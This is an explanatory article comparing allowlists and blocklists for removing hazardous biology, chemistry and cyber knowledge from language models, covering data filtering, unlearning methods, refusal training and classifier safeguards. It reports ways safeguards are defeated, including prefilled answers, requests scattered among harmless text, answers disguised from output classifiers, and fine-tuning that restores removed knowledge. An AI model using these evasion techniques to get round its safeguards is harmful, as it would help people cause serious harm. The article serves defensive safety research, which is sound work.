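# Allowlists and Blocklists for Dangerous Knowledge in AI Models

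## How language models acquire dangerous knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Further training can adapt it to answer questions, write software or explain a scientific paper. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. A training procedure sets the weights by running the model over an enormous quantity of text, so what the model learns depends largely on what the text contains.

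Some of the text used to train language models covers subjects that could help a person do serious harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and computer security. A developer who wants a model without such knowledge can use a blocklist, removing specified content and keeping everything else, or an allowlist, keeping only specified content.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather text from across the internet, clean it, and have the model predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says this process involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months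 of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Language models acquire knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model that gives a high probability to "Lima" after "the capital of Peru is" has in effect stored a fact about Peru, and one that predicts the next step of a laboratory protocol has learned something about laboratory work. Training works the same way on a virology paper as on a bread recipe.

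Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape a model's conduct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A model usually learns to decline harmful requests at this stage. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so people who cannot afford to build a large model can still alter one.

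### Dual-use knowledge that nobody asked for

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. Models learn it from their training data, as they learn everything else. That data includes virology papers, for example, because they are part of the scientific literature. A model that has learned from them may be better at helping both vaccine researchers and people who want to cause harm.

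A language model can acquire dangerous knowledge without its developer intending it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity, and it judged that whatever skill the model showed there probably came from general ability. Deleting the obvious documents does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept.

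Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's 2025 models tested well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the company can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and stronger model, could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which states that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

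It is harder to say how much this raises the real danger, because the evidence is firmer on what models can explain than on what people could build with those explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But an attacker would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think those barriers remain high for novices. Early studies found that people working with an AI model did little or no better than people with only the internet, but those studies were small and used models that are now old. A more recent study, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially on tasks chosen to stand in for dangerous ones.

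### Knowing something and being willing to say it

A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because its weights do not hold the answer, or because training has made a refusal more likely than the answer. The two cases can look the same in the model's output. "Willingness" here means how readily a model produces what it can produce, and implies nothing about whether it has wishes.

Most safeguards make a model more likely to refuse requests, or screen what passes between the model and its users. For example, when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology queries, which amounts to a very broad blocklist applied to requests. The block limited what users could obtain but did not remove the model's knowledge of biology.

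If a model's weights hold a dangerous answer, some rewording of the question may get past the safeguard and bring it out, and attackers keep finding new rewordings. If the weights do not hold the answer, rewording alone cannot produce it, although a user might supply the missing material from elsewhere. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

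Tests of what a model knows differ from tests of what it is willing to say. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a refusal benchmark that scores how well a model balances safety and usefulness in response to biology questions. A good result is evidence about the model's willingness to answer, but it doesn't show what the model would say if someone trained the refusals away.

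### Open and closed weights

Whether a developer can control the use of a model after release depends on who holds the weights. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can monitor for misuse, filter questions and answers, ban users, fix failed safeguards, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't apply any of these measures to someone who runs it on a private machine.

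Once a model's weights are released, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into them. Refusal training is one, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also stresses that release is permanent, since nobody can recall the copies. The difference between a model that lacks dangerous knowledge and one that refuses to share it therefore matters more for open-weight models. Closed models have other defences besides refusal, but in an open-weight model refusal may be the only one. If the model never acquired the knowledge, an attacker would at least have to add it.

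Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through their servers, and thieves could steal closed weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Open weights have benefits for users, who can keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt a model to a neglected language, and for researchers, who can study its internals.

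Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. AISI found that leading open-weight models in 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these figures to other subjects. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined a model that Moonshot AI had released on 16 July 2026 and planned to make downloadable by 27 July. TechInformed reports that the agencies found the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests, and that Moonshot has since published the weights.

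### How researchers test for missing knowledge

To remove a subject from a model, a developer first needs examples that define it. A forget set contains examples of what the model should lack, and a retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Researchers use the two sets mostly in unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge or skills. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for instance, used biology research papers as a forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a retain set. Both sets are only samples, so a great deal of material belongs to neither, and whether the model retains knowledge of that material depends on the method.

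Experiments with real weapons knowledge might break national security law or an arms treaty, and publishing the results could spread the information. Many studies therefore use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one. For example, a team might try to remove medicine from a model and then check that the model retains the rest of biology. The results may not apply to the dangerous subject, because medicine may overlap with its neighbouring subjects more or less than the dangerous subject does with its own.

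The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is more closely related to hazardous knowledge, with multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge, and removed those they considered sensitive. In cybersecurity, Li and colleagues want a model to keep the general knowledge that ransomware is a type of malware, and they test reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. They counted 4,157 questions in their 2024 paper. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes a version with roughly 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

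Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small general-purpose chat model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions and 42.9% on the cybersecurity ones before any unlearning, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 45.8%. Ordinary training had evidently given the models much of this knowledge, more in biology than in cybersecurity.

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help with harm. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because it may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a working sequence of steps. A model can also score low because it does not give answers it holds, so the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to see whether it could recover the right answers.

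While writing the WMDP benchmark, its developers set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They used these to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for dangerous knowledge. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, though the test covered only two models and one subject.

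WMDP is mainly useful for testing blocklists, because it measures whether a model has lost knowledge of named subjects. To check what other knowledge the model has lost, researchers usually add a general test such as MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across many academic subjects.

Researchers use a relearning test to measure how durable the removal is, which none of these scores shows. They fine-tune the model on the missing subject and measure how much training restores the ability. If a developer has removed medicine, for example, a tester might train the model on medical textbooks and record how many tokens it needs before its medical score matches that of an untreated model. Quick recovery suggests that the removal method hid the knowledge but left most of it in place, while slow recovery suggests that the model is learning the subject more or less afresh. Any capable model will eventually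 learn a subject from enough good material, so the test can show how much training an attacker would need but can't guarantee that the knowledge will stay out. Because a person with downloaded weights can do much the same thing, the test is one of the main measures of tamper resistance, which is how much modification a safeguard withstands before it fails.

Filters that pick out hazardous text need to be scored on precision and recall. Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents, 50 of them hazardous, and a filter flags 80, of which 40 are hazardous. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. If the developer discards everything flagged, 40 harmless documents are lost and 10 hazardous ones remain. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide because a filter that flagged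 nothing would still classify 950 of the 1,000 documents correctly.

A developer can usually raise a filter's recall by accepting lower precision. If the developer broadens the same filter so that it flags 200 documents and catches 49 of the 50 hazardous ones, recall rises to 98% and precision drops to 24.5%. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this tradeoff when they designed their filters for training data, preferring to remove too much rather than miss hazardous text. Calculating both figures requires someone to have already decided which 50 documents are hazardous.

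## What distinguishes an allowlist from a blocklist

An allowlist excludes text that no one has classified as either wanted or hazardous, while a blocklist includes it. Most pretraining text is unclassified in this way, because nobody reads most of what developers gather. Computer security has the same choice between denying and permitting by default.

### The formal definition

Let U stand for everything a model could learn, K for the part that a developer has approved, and R for the part that the developer has named as hazardous. An allowlist admits K. A blocklist admits U minus R, which is everything except what the developer named. As long as K and R have nothing in common, both rules admit all of K and exclude all of R. They differ exactly on what lies in neither:

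(U minus R) minus K = U minus (K ∪ R)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents and has approved 300 of them and labeled 50 as hazardous. The allowlist keeps the 300 approved documents, while the blocklist keeps the 950 that were not labeled hazardous. The difference is the 650 documents that nobody judged. It would shrink as reviewers labeled those documents approved or hazardous, and disappear once they had labeled them all.

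Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, similarly divide training data into a forget set, a retain set and unlabelled data. They compare their own method with data filtering, which they implement as a blocklist by dropping the forget set and training on everything else. In their experiment on English Wikipedia, the forget set was biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They assigned a random 10% of the remaining data to the retain set and left the rest unlabelled. The blocklist therefore kept about 96% of the tokens, whereas an allowlist consisting of the retain set would have kept just under 10%.

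For example, a developer building a model for schools, with medicine as a proxy domain, might approve school textbooks (K) and identify texts on treating human patients (R) as hazardous.

| Invented document | Where it falls | Allowlist | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook chapter on photosynthesis | K | In | In |
| A hospital manual on drug doses | R | Out | Out |
| A textbook chapter on the heart that explains how doctors treat heart attacks | Both K and R | In | Out |
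| A veterinary manual on drug doses | Neither | Out | In |
| A guide to repairing accordions | Neither | Out | In |

A model could learn a good deal about human drug doses from the veterinary manual and nothing about them from the accordion guide. But neither list mentions veterinary medicine or accordions, so each rule treats the two documents alike. The allowlist excludes both, which keeps out a hazard the developer overlooked but also loses a harmless guide, while the blocklist keeps both. Separating them would require a judgement that nobody has yet made. Much of the disagreement about the two approaches is over how much of the material nobody has assessed is hazardous, like the manual, and how much is harmless, like the guide.

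The heart chapter belongs to both K and R, so the developer needs another rule for conflicts. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing AI agents. They look for entries that overlap between the filter's two lists and assign each to one list, because conflicting entries make the classifier less certain.

Even if a developer puts every document on exactly one list, an approved document can still teach something the blocklist was supposed to keep out. *DUSK* (2025), a paper on unlearning, points out that the same information frequently appears in both the forget and retain sets in different words, though researchers often assume the sets contain separate knowledge. The edges of a subject can also be unclear. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes models trained on a single domain, raises the question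 of where the analysis of one kind of beam ends and general structural mechanics begins.

### Casper's passive and active scoping

Stephen Casper (2023) drew much the same distinction in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, between passive and active scoping. Scoping means limiting a model to the abilities or tasks its intended use requires. In passive scoping, which he likens to a "whitelist", the developer makes the model generally incapable of anything except the desired task. In active scoping, the "blacklist" approach, the developer makes it incapable of a specific set of undesirable things.

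Casper argued that advanced AI systems in high-stakes settings should know only what they need for their intended application. He accepted that many models will need broad abilities, but an image generator, for example, can be useful without being able to make fake pornography of real people. One of his main reasons was that developers can't anticipate every failure before release. Someone may find an unexpected misuse, or the model may contain a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A model that lacks abilities outside its intended use may avoid such problems even if its developer never learns of them. This reasoning supports passive scoping much more than active scoping, which starts from a list of known problems.

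Casper had two doubts about relying on curated training data. Models can probably learn to do bad things from text that seems benign, because so many abilities are dual-use. Models trained on highly curated text may also not be capable enough to be adapted to the work people want from them. He still thought data curation was powerful and probably underrated.

Casper divided the things a developer might want to remove into facts, tendencies and skills. He added skills after a reader, Thomas Kwa, suggested the category. A fact links particular things, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris. Dishonesty is a tendency, and the ability to write a certain kind of code is a skill. He expected that the three kinds might take different methods to remove.

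Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that it works on precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of documents teach it, whereas a model can be toxic or go along with a harmful request without knowing anything precise. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on different mixtures of text. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on text rated safe continued harmful requests most often. Models also trained on rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals did so less often. This result concerns a tendency, and the filter was a blocklist because it removed text rated harmful.

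Casper also set out eight things that a good scoping method should achieve:

- The model fails at unwanted tasks in ordinary conversation.
- It also fails in unusual conditions, such as a test in a language with little training data.
- Adversarial prompts do not bring the ability out.
- Fine-tuning on a small amount of data does not restore it.
- The model cannot easily pick the ability up from documents in its prompt.
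- Nobody can extract the knowledge from the model's internal workings.
- The method does better than simply instructing the model to pretend it lacks the knowledge.
- Performance on desired tasks does not suffer.

The first six items are about unwanted abilities, and a tester has to name an ability before testing for it. This is easy enough with a blocklist because the developer has already named what should be missing. With an allowlist, the tester would also have to sample subjects that the developer never listed. Casper's benchmark outline calls for a dataset of desirable things to evaluate passive methods and a dataset of undesirable things to evaluate active ones.

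### Where developers apply the lists

A developer can apply either kind of list to the training data, to the weights of a trained model, or to its outputs and users. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) applied an allowlist to training data by training a model with 5 billion parameters only on text suitable for US elementary schools. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filters are blocklists applied to training data.

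A developer who applies either kind of list to a model's weights starts with a model that has already learned too much. Unlearning is a blocklist approach because it aims to remove only specified knowledge. An allowlist would keep only what a chosen task needs, for example by pruning (deleting parts of the network). *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studied pruning as a way to make narrow models. It tested whether the pruned models kept the chosen skill, but not what they could still do outside their task.

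Restrictions on outputs and users leave the model's knowledge in place. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, gives the example of a laboratory that lets approved users, such as external auditors, fine-tune a model and use its full abilities, while everyone else gets a more limited version. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) borrows the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, from automated driving. It calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. If a developer permitted only the uses that passed, those uses would form an allowlist.

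| Point of application | Allowlist | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train only on approved text, such as elementary-school material | Remove text flagged as hazardous and train on the rest |
| Weights | Keep only the skills a chosen task needs, by pruning or by distillation on approved material | Unlearn named knowledge and leave the rest of the model alone |
| Outputs or users | Answer only requests that fall within approved tasks, or give full access only to approved users | Refuse or filter named kinds of request, or ban particular users |

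Pal and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of list on requests and outputs. They assembled 2,180 messages to and from four imagined assistants for office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. Some messages were legitimate, some were attacks, and some were harmless but out of scope, such as a sensible travel request sent to the banking assistant. The blocklist caught 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of the out-of-scope messages. An allowlist, revised once after the team studied its mistakes, caught at least 96.8% of the attacks and 93.5% of the out-of-scope messages. Overall accuracy was 71.2% for the blocklist and 95.9% for the allowlist.

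Using both lists together scored 94.9%, slightly worse than using the allowlist alone, because the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. The allowlist's 3.6% is a little surprising, since Pal and colleagues also warn that allowlists often block legitimate users in practice because nobody can write down every legitimate request.

However, the test favoured the allowlist. The team labelled the messages using the same allowlist that the filter enforced, so anything outside that list counted as something to block. The blocklist mainly described attacks, and most of what it missed was harmless. The 14.5% figure illustrates how a blocklist treats material that nobody has judged, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous material gets through.

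### Hard cases

A filter that admits every document it doesn't flag is a blocklist, even when a model is trained from scratch on only the documents that pass. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter of this kind. They used a language model to draw up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on proxy subjects, then searched the training data for those terms. The 91.58% of pretraining documents with too few matches went into the training set without further review, and a document on a subject that nobody had thought of would have gone in with them. Casper's terms can mislead here, because he classes data curation as passive scoping, and a developer can curate data with either kind of list.

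The procedure that produced the LittleLearner data is an allowlist as a whole, because a page has to be classified as elementary-school material to be included, even though several steps remove pages. These steps discard pages on which more than 5% of the words are ones that people typically learn after the age of 12, and any page with recognisable algebraic notation. About 10% of the words in the source text had no rating for the age at which people learn them. Instead of letting these words through, the team estimated an age for each from how common it was.

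Quality filters are often allowlists, but they don't select for safety. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages. Its creators had a language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier on most of those scores, and kept only the pages it scored 3 or above. This cut the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The filter excludes pages with no recognisable educational value, whatever their subject, but a clear explanation of something hazardous could score well. The creators steered the scoring towards school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. Even so, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers better than one trained on the larger collection.

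Sam and colleagues cite earlier work that found that harmful examples remain in educational datasets of this kind. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) added separate safety scores to the sample of pages used to train the educational classifier, which would have been unnecessary if educational value were a good guide to safety.

FineWeb-Edu also involves a blocklist. The processing begins by discarding web addresses on a list of adult sites, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a later dataset built from FineWeb. When a document has to pass both kinds of list, the developer keeps K minus R. Unjudged material stays out, so the combination counts as an allowlist with exceptions.

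A very broad blocklist can be hard to tell from an allowlist. Besides the filter that removed only biology articles, Shilov and colleagues tested a strict one that also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They used a Wikipedia service that scores articles on 64 topics, and assigned each article its highest-scoring topic. If a filter of this type removed every topic except history and geography, it would keep the same articles as an allowlist of history and geography, because every article has exactly one topic. If someone then added a new topic, the blocklist would keep articles on it until the developer blocked the topic, while the allowlist would exclude them until the developer approved it. Anthropic's block on almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5 was likewise a broad blocklist, because it didn't stop requests that weren't identified as biology.

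Unlearning methods that use a retain set alongside the forget set are blocklists, at least in intention. They start from a complete model and try to remove something, so knowledge that appears in neither set is supposed to stay. The retain set is not an allowlist, because it is only a sample of what the model is allowed to know. *CURaTE* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks, too few to cover all of it.

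In practice, unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody has judged safe or dangerous. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the retain set, the training examples of knowledge to keep, in effect determines what a model forgets, because the knowledge to be kept is "everything else" and nobody can list it all. They tried to remove knowledge of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model, then asked it which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". With an older set of training examples, in which the word appeared only in material to be forgotten, the model gave a wrong or garbled answer after every unlearning method except the team's own.

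The choice of examples made a large difference. The untreated model correctly answered 51.1% of the questions about knowledge it was meant to keep. Gradient difference trains a model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set. After this training, the score was 23.8% with the older examples and 45.2% with examples that marked the boundary in more detail. A developer who intends a blocklist may therefore unintentionally remove other knowledge, mostly close to the forgotten subject, and the retain set affects how much is lost.

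Distillation from an unlearned model is a hybrid of an allowlist and a blocklist. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppress a skill in a trained model, the teacher, and then train a randomly initialized student to imitate the teacher's outputs. In one experiment, they wanted to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. The training data also contained ordinary English web pages, which were in neither the retain set nor the forget set.

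The suppression is a blocklist because the team named the skills to remove. But the student starts with no knowledge, as it would under an allowlist, and learns only what the teacher's outputs convey. A subject that neither set covers will reach the student if it appears in the training text and the teacher's knowledge of it survived the suppression. If it never appears, it will probably be lost. Retain-only distillation, in which the student is trained on the teacher's outputs only for approved material, would make the procedure an allowlist.

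## Blocklists applied after training: refusals, filters and unlearning

A developer whose model has already learned hazardous material can train it to refuse, screen its conversations with separate programs, or try to make it unlearn the material. All three are blocklists because each requires someone to describe the hazard or supply examples of it.

### Refusal training

To train refusals, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model to make the refusal more probable. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that picks the refusal at random from 100 stock replies such as "I don't know". The loss is −log p(refusal | request), which falls as the refusal becomes more likely. Another version, direct preference optimisation, pairs each request with both a refusal and a harmful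 answer, and raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer.

Neither objective depends on whether the model still contains the answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with refusal training, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without an attack, and with 38.1% on average across ten conditions, nine of which were attacks. When the attacker wrote the start of the model's answer, compliance reached 84.9%, which suggests that the refusals depended heavily on how a reply began.

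Refusal training can also make models say "I don't know" to questions they should answer. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual training on a retain set did not prevent this.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier here is a separate program that scores text for harm and blocks anything above a threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system in which developers write a "constitution", rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model generates example conversations from the rules to train the classifiers. Although the rules also describe permitted requests, the system is still a blocklist because it blocks only what scores as harmful.

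Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. The system also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

That system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless-looking pieces of text, or have the model disguise its answer from a classifier that could not see the question. Such tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other tricks that reduce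 the score less.

The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. When the first stage wrongly flags an exchange, this usually adds some computation but does not lead to a refusal.

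In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads activations the protected model already computes. The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. The team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not trigger it, and gave the highest-scoring passages the most weight in training. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

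To test each version, Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of a set of dangerous questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
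|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. The exchange classifier had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, a difference too small to show that the final system is more robust. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000, less than half the earlier design's rate of 13 in 695,000, though the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

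The final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first published system, but the version of the earlier design in the 2026 tests refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% is also an average over all users, and people who ask about biology or chemistry probably get far more refusals than people who ask about other subjects.

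Anthropic's later systems cover more subjects and accept more false alarms. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 sends flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity, biology and distillation to a weaker model. This happens less than 5% of the time, and outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in that area, and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. These classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

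### Four methods of unlearning

The four unlearning methods described here all adjust the weights to reduce a loss with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set. They differ mainly in how they handle the hazardous text.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient difference minimises

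loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The minus sign makes hazardous text less probable with each update. The retain term keeps wanted text probable, and α sets the balance between the two.

The forget term has no natural stopping point, because it rewards a higher loss and the loss keeps rising as the probability of a hazardous token falls. The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.01, and 13.8 at one in a million. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) warns that this often makes the model collapse. Yuan and colleagues give a milder example, in which a model correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over. Even without such damage, the method may not remove the fact. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the lost probability may move to a synonym.

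Maximum entropy gives training a definite target. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over all possible next tokens, and equals −Σ p log p. For four possible tokens with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.17. With 25% each, it is 1.39, the maximum. The method raises the entropy of each prediction on the forget set until all tokens are equally likely, while a retain term protects predictions on other text. *BLADE* (2026) stops adjusting a prediction once its entropy reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum, because further changes would damage other knowledge for no benefit.

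The usual justification is that a flat prediction resembles ignorance. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) uses high entropy to approximate a model that never learned a fact, and applies it only to the tokens that carry the knowledge. But a model that never learned a fact can also make up an answer. When Yuan and colleagues questioned a model that had never seen certain facts about invented authors, a second model judged 74% of its answers to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. They prefer maximum entropy partly because they want to keep an unlearned model from doing this.

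Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The developer chooses a layer, picks a random direction u, and keeps it fixed. Training then minimises

loss = ‖new activations − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × ‖new activations − old activations‖² on the retain set

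Here ‖ ‖² is a squared distance averaged over tokens, and c is a large number. Training moves the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector that later layers process poorly, while keeping the activations on the retain set close to those of the original model.

On the Mixtral-8x7B model, RMU reduced the WMDP biology score from 74.8% to 34.0% and the cybersecurity score from 52.0% to 30.8%, where guessing yields 25%. The MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, fell only from 68.2% to 67.1%. Three older methods, tested on the smaller Zephyr-7B, left the biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and damaged general ability much more. However, RMU also removed much knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try it on chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

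RMU is also hard to tune. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most settings either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed it. Even a well-tuned model can answer harmless questions badly. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set in such a question can disrupt the answer.

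Circuit breaking grew out of RMU, but aims to interrupt harmful answers as the model produces them. Zou and colleagues use a "circuit breaker set" of harmful text and minimise

loss = w × max(0, cosine similarity of new and old activations) on the circuit breaker set + v × ‖new activations − old activations‖ on the retain set

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction until the two are at right angles. It starts with all the weight on w and gradually shifts it until w and v are equal.

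With circuit breaking, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across the same ten conditions, while its score on a set of general tests fell only from 68.8% to 68.3%. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later disputed the claims of robustness in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

The methods need different kinds of lists. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that gradient difference worked best when the forget set contained the tested facts in the same format as the test, while RMU did better when the forget set was only related to those facts. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breaking requires good coverage of harmful outputs but no list of the requests that might produce them. They delete the requests from some training examples because a model trained to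 refuse would otherwise do so and never produce the activations they want to change.

| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Harmful requests |
| Classifiers | Written rules, from which a model generates examples |
| Gradient difference | Text stating the facts to be forgotten |
| Maximum entropy | Text to be forgotten, and in some versions the tokens that carry the knowledge |
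| RMU | A sample of documents on the subject, such as biology papers |
| Circuit breaking | Harmful answers |

### How much knowledge stays in the weights

Li and colleagues, who introduced the unlearning method RMU, said that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", whereas refusal training only suppresses it. Two tests gave some support for this. Probes trained on the activations of RMU models did barely better than guessing. An automated attack broke the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version. But the attack used only two prompts, and neither test involved retraining the model.

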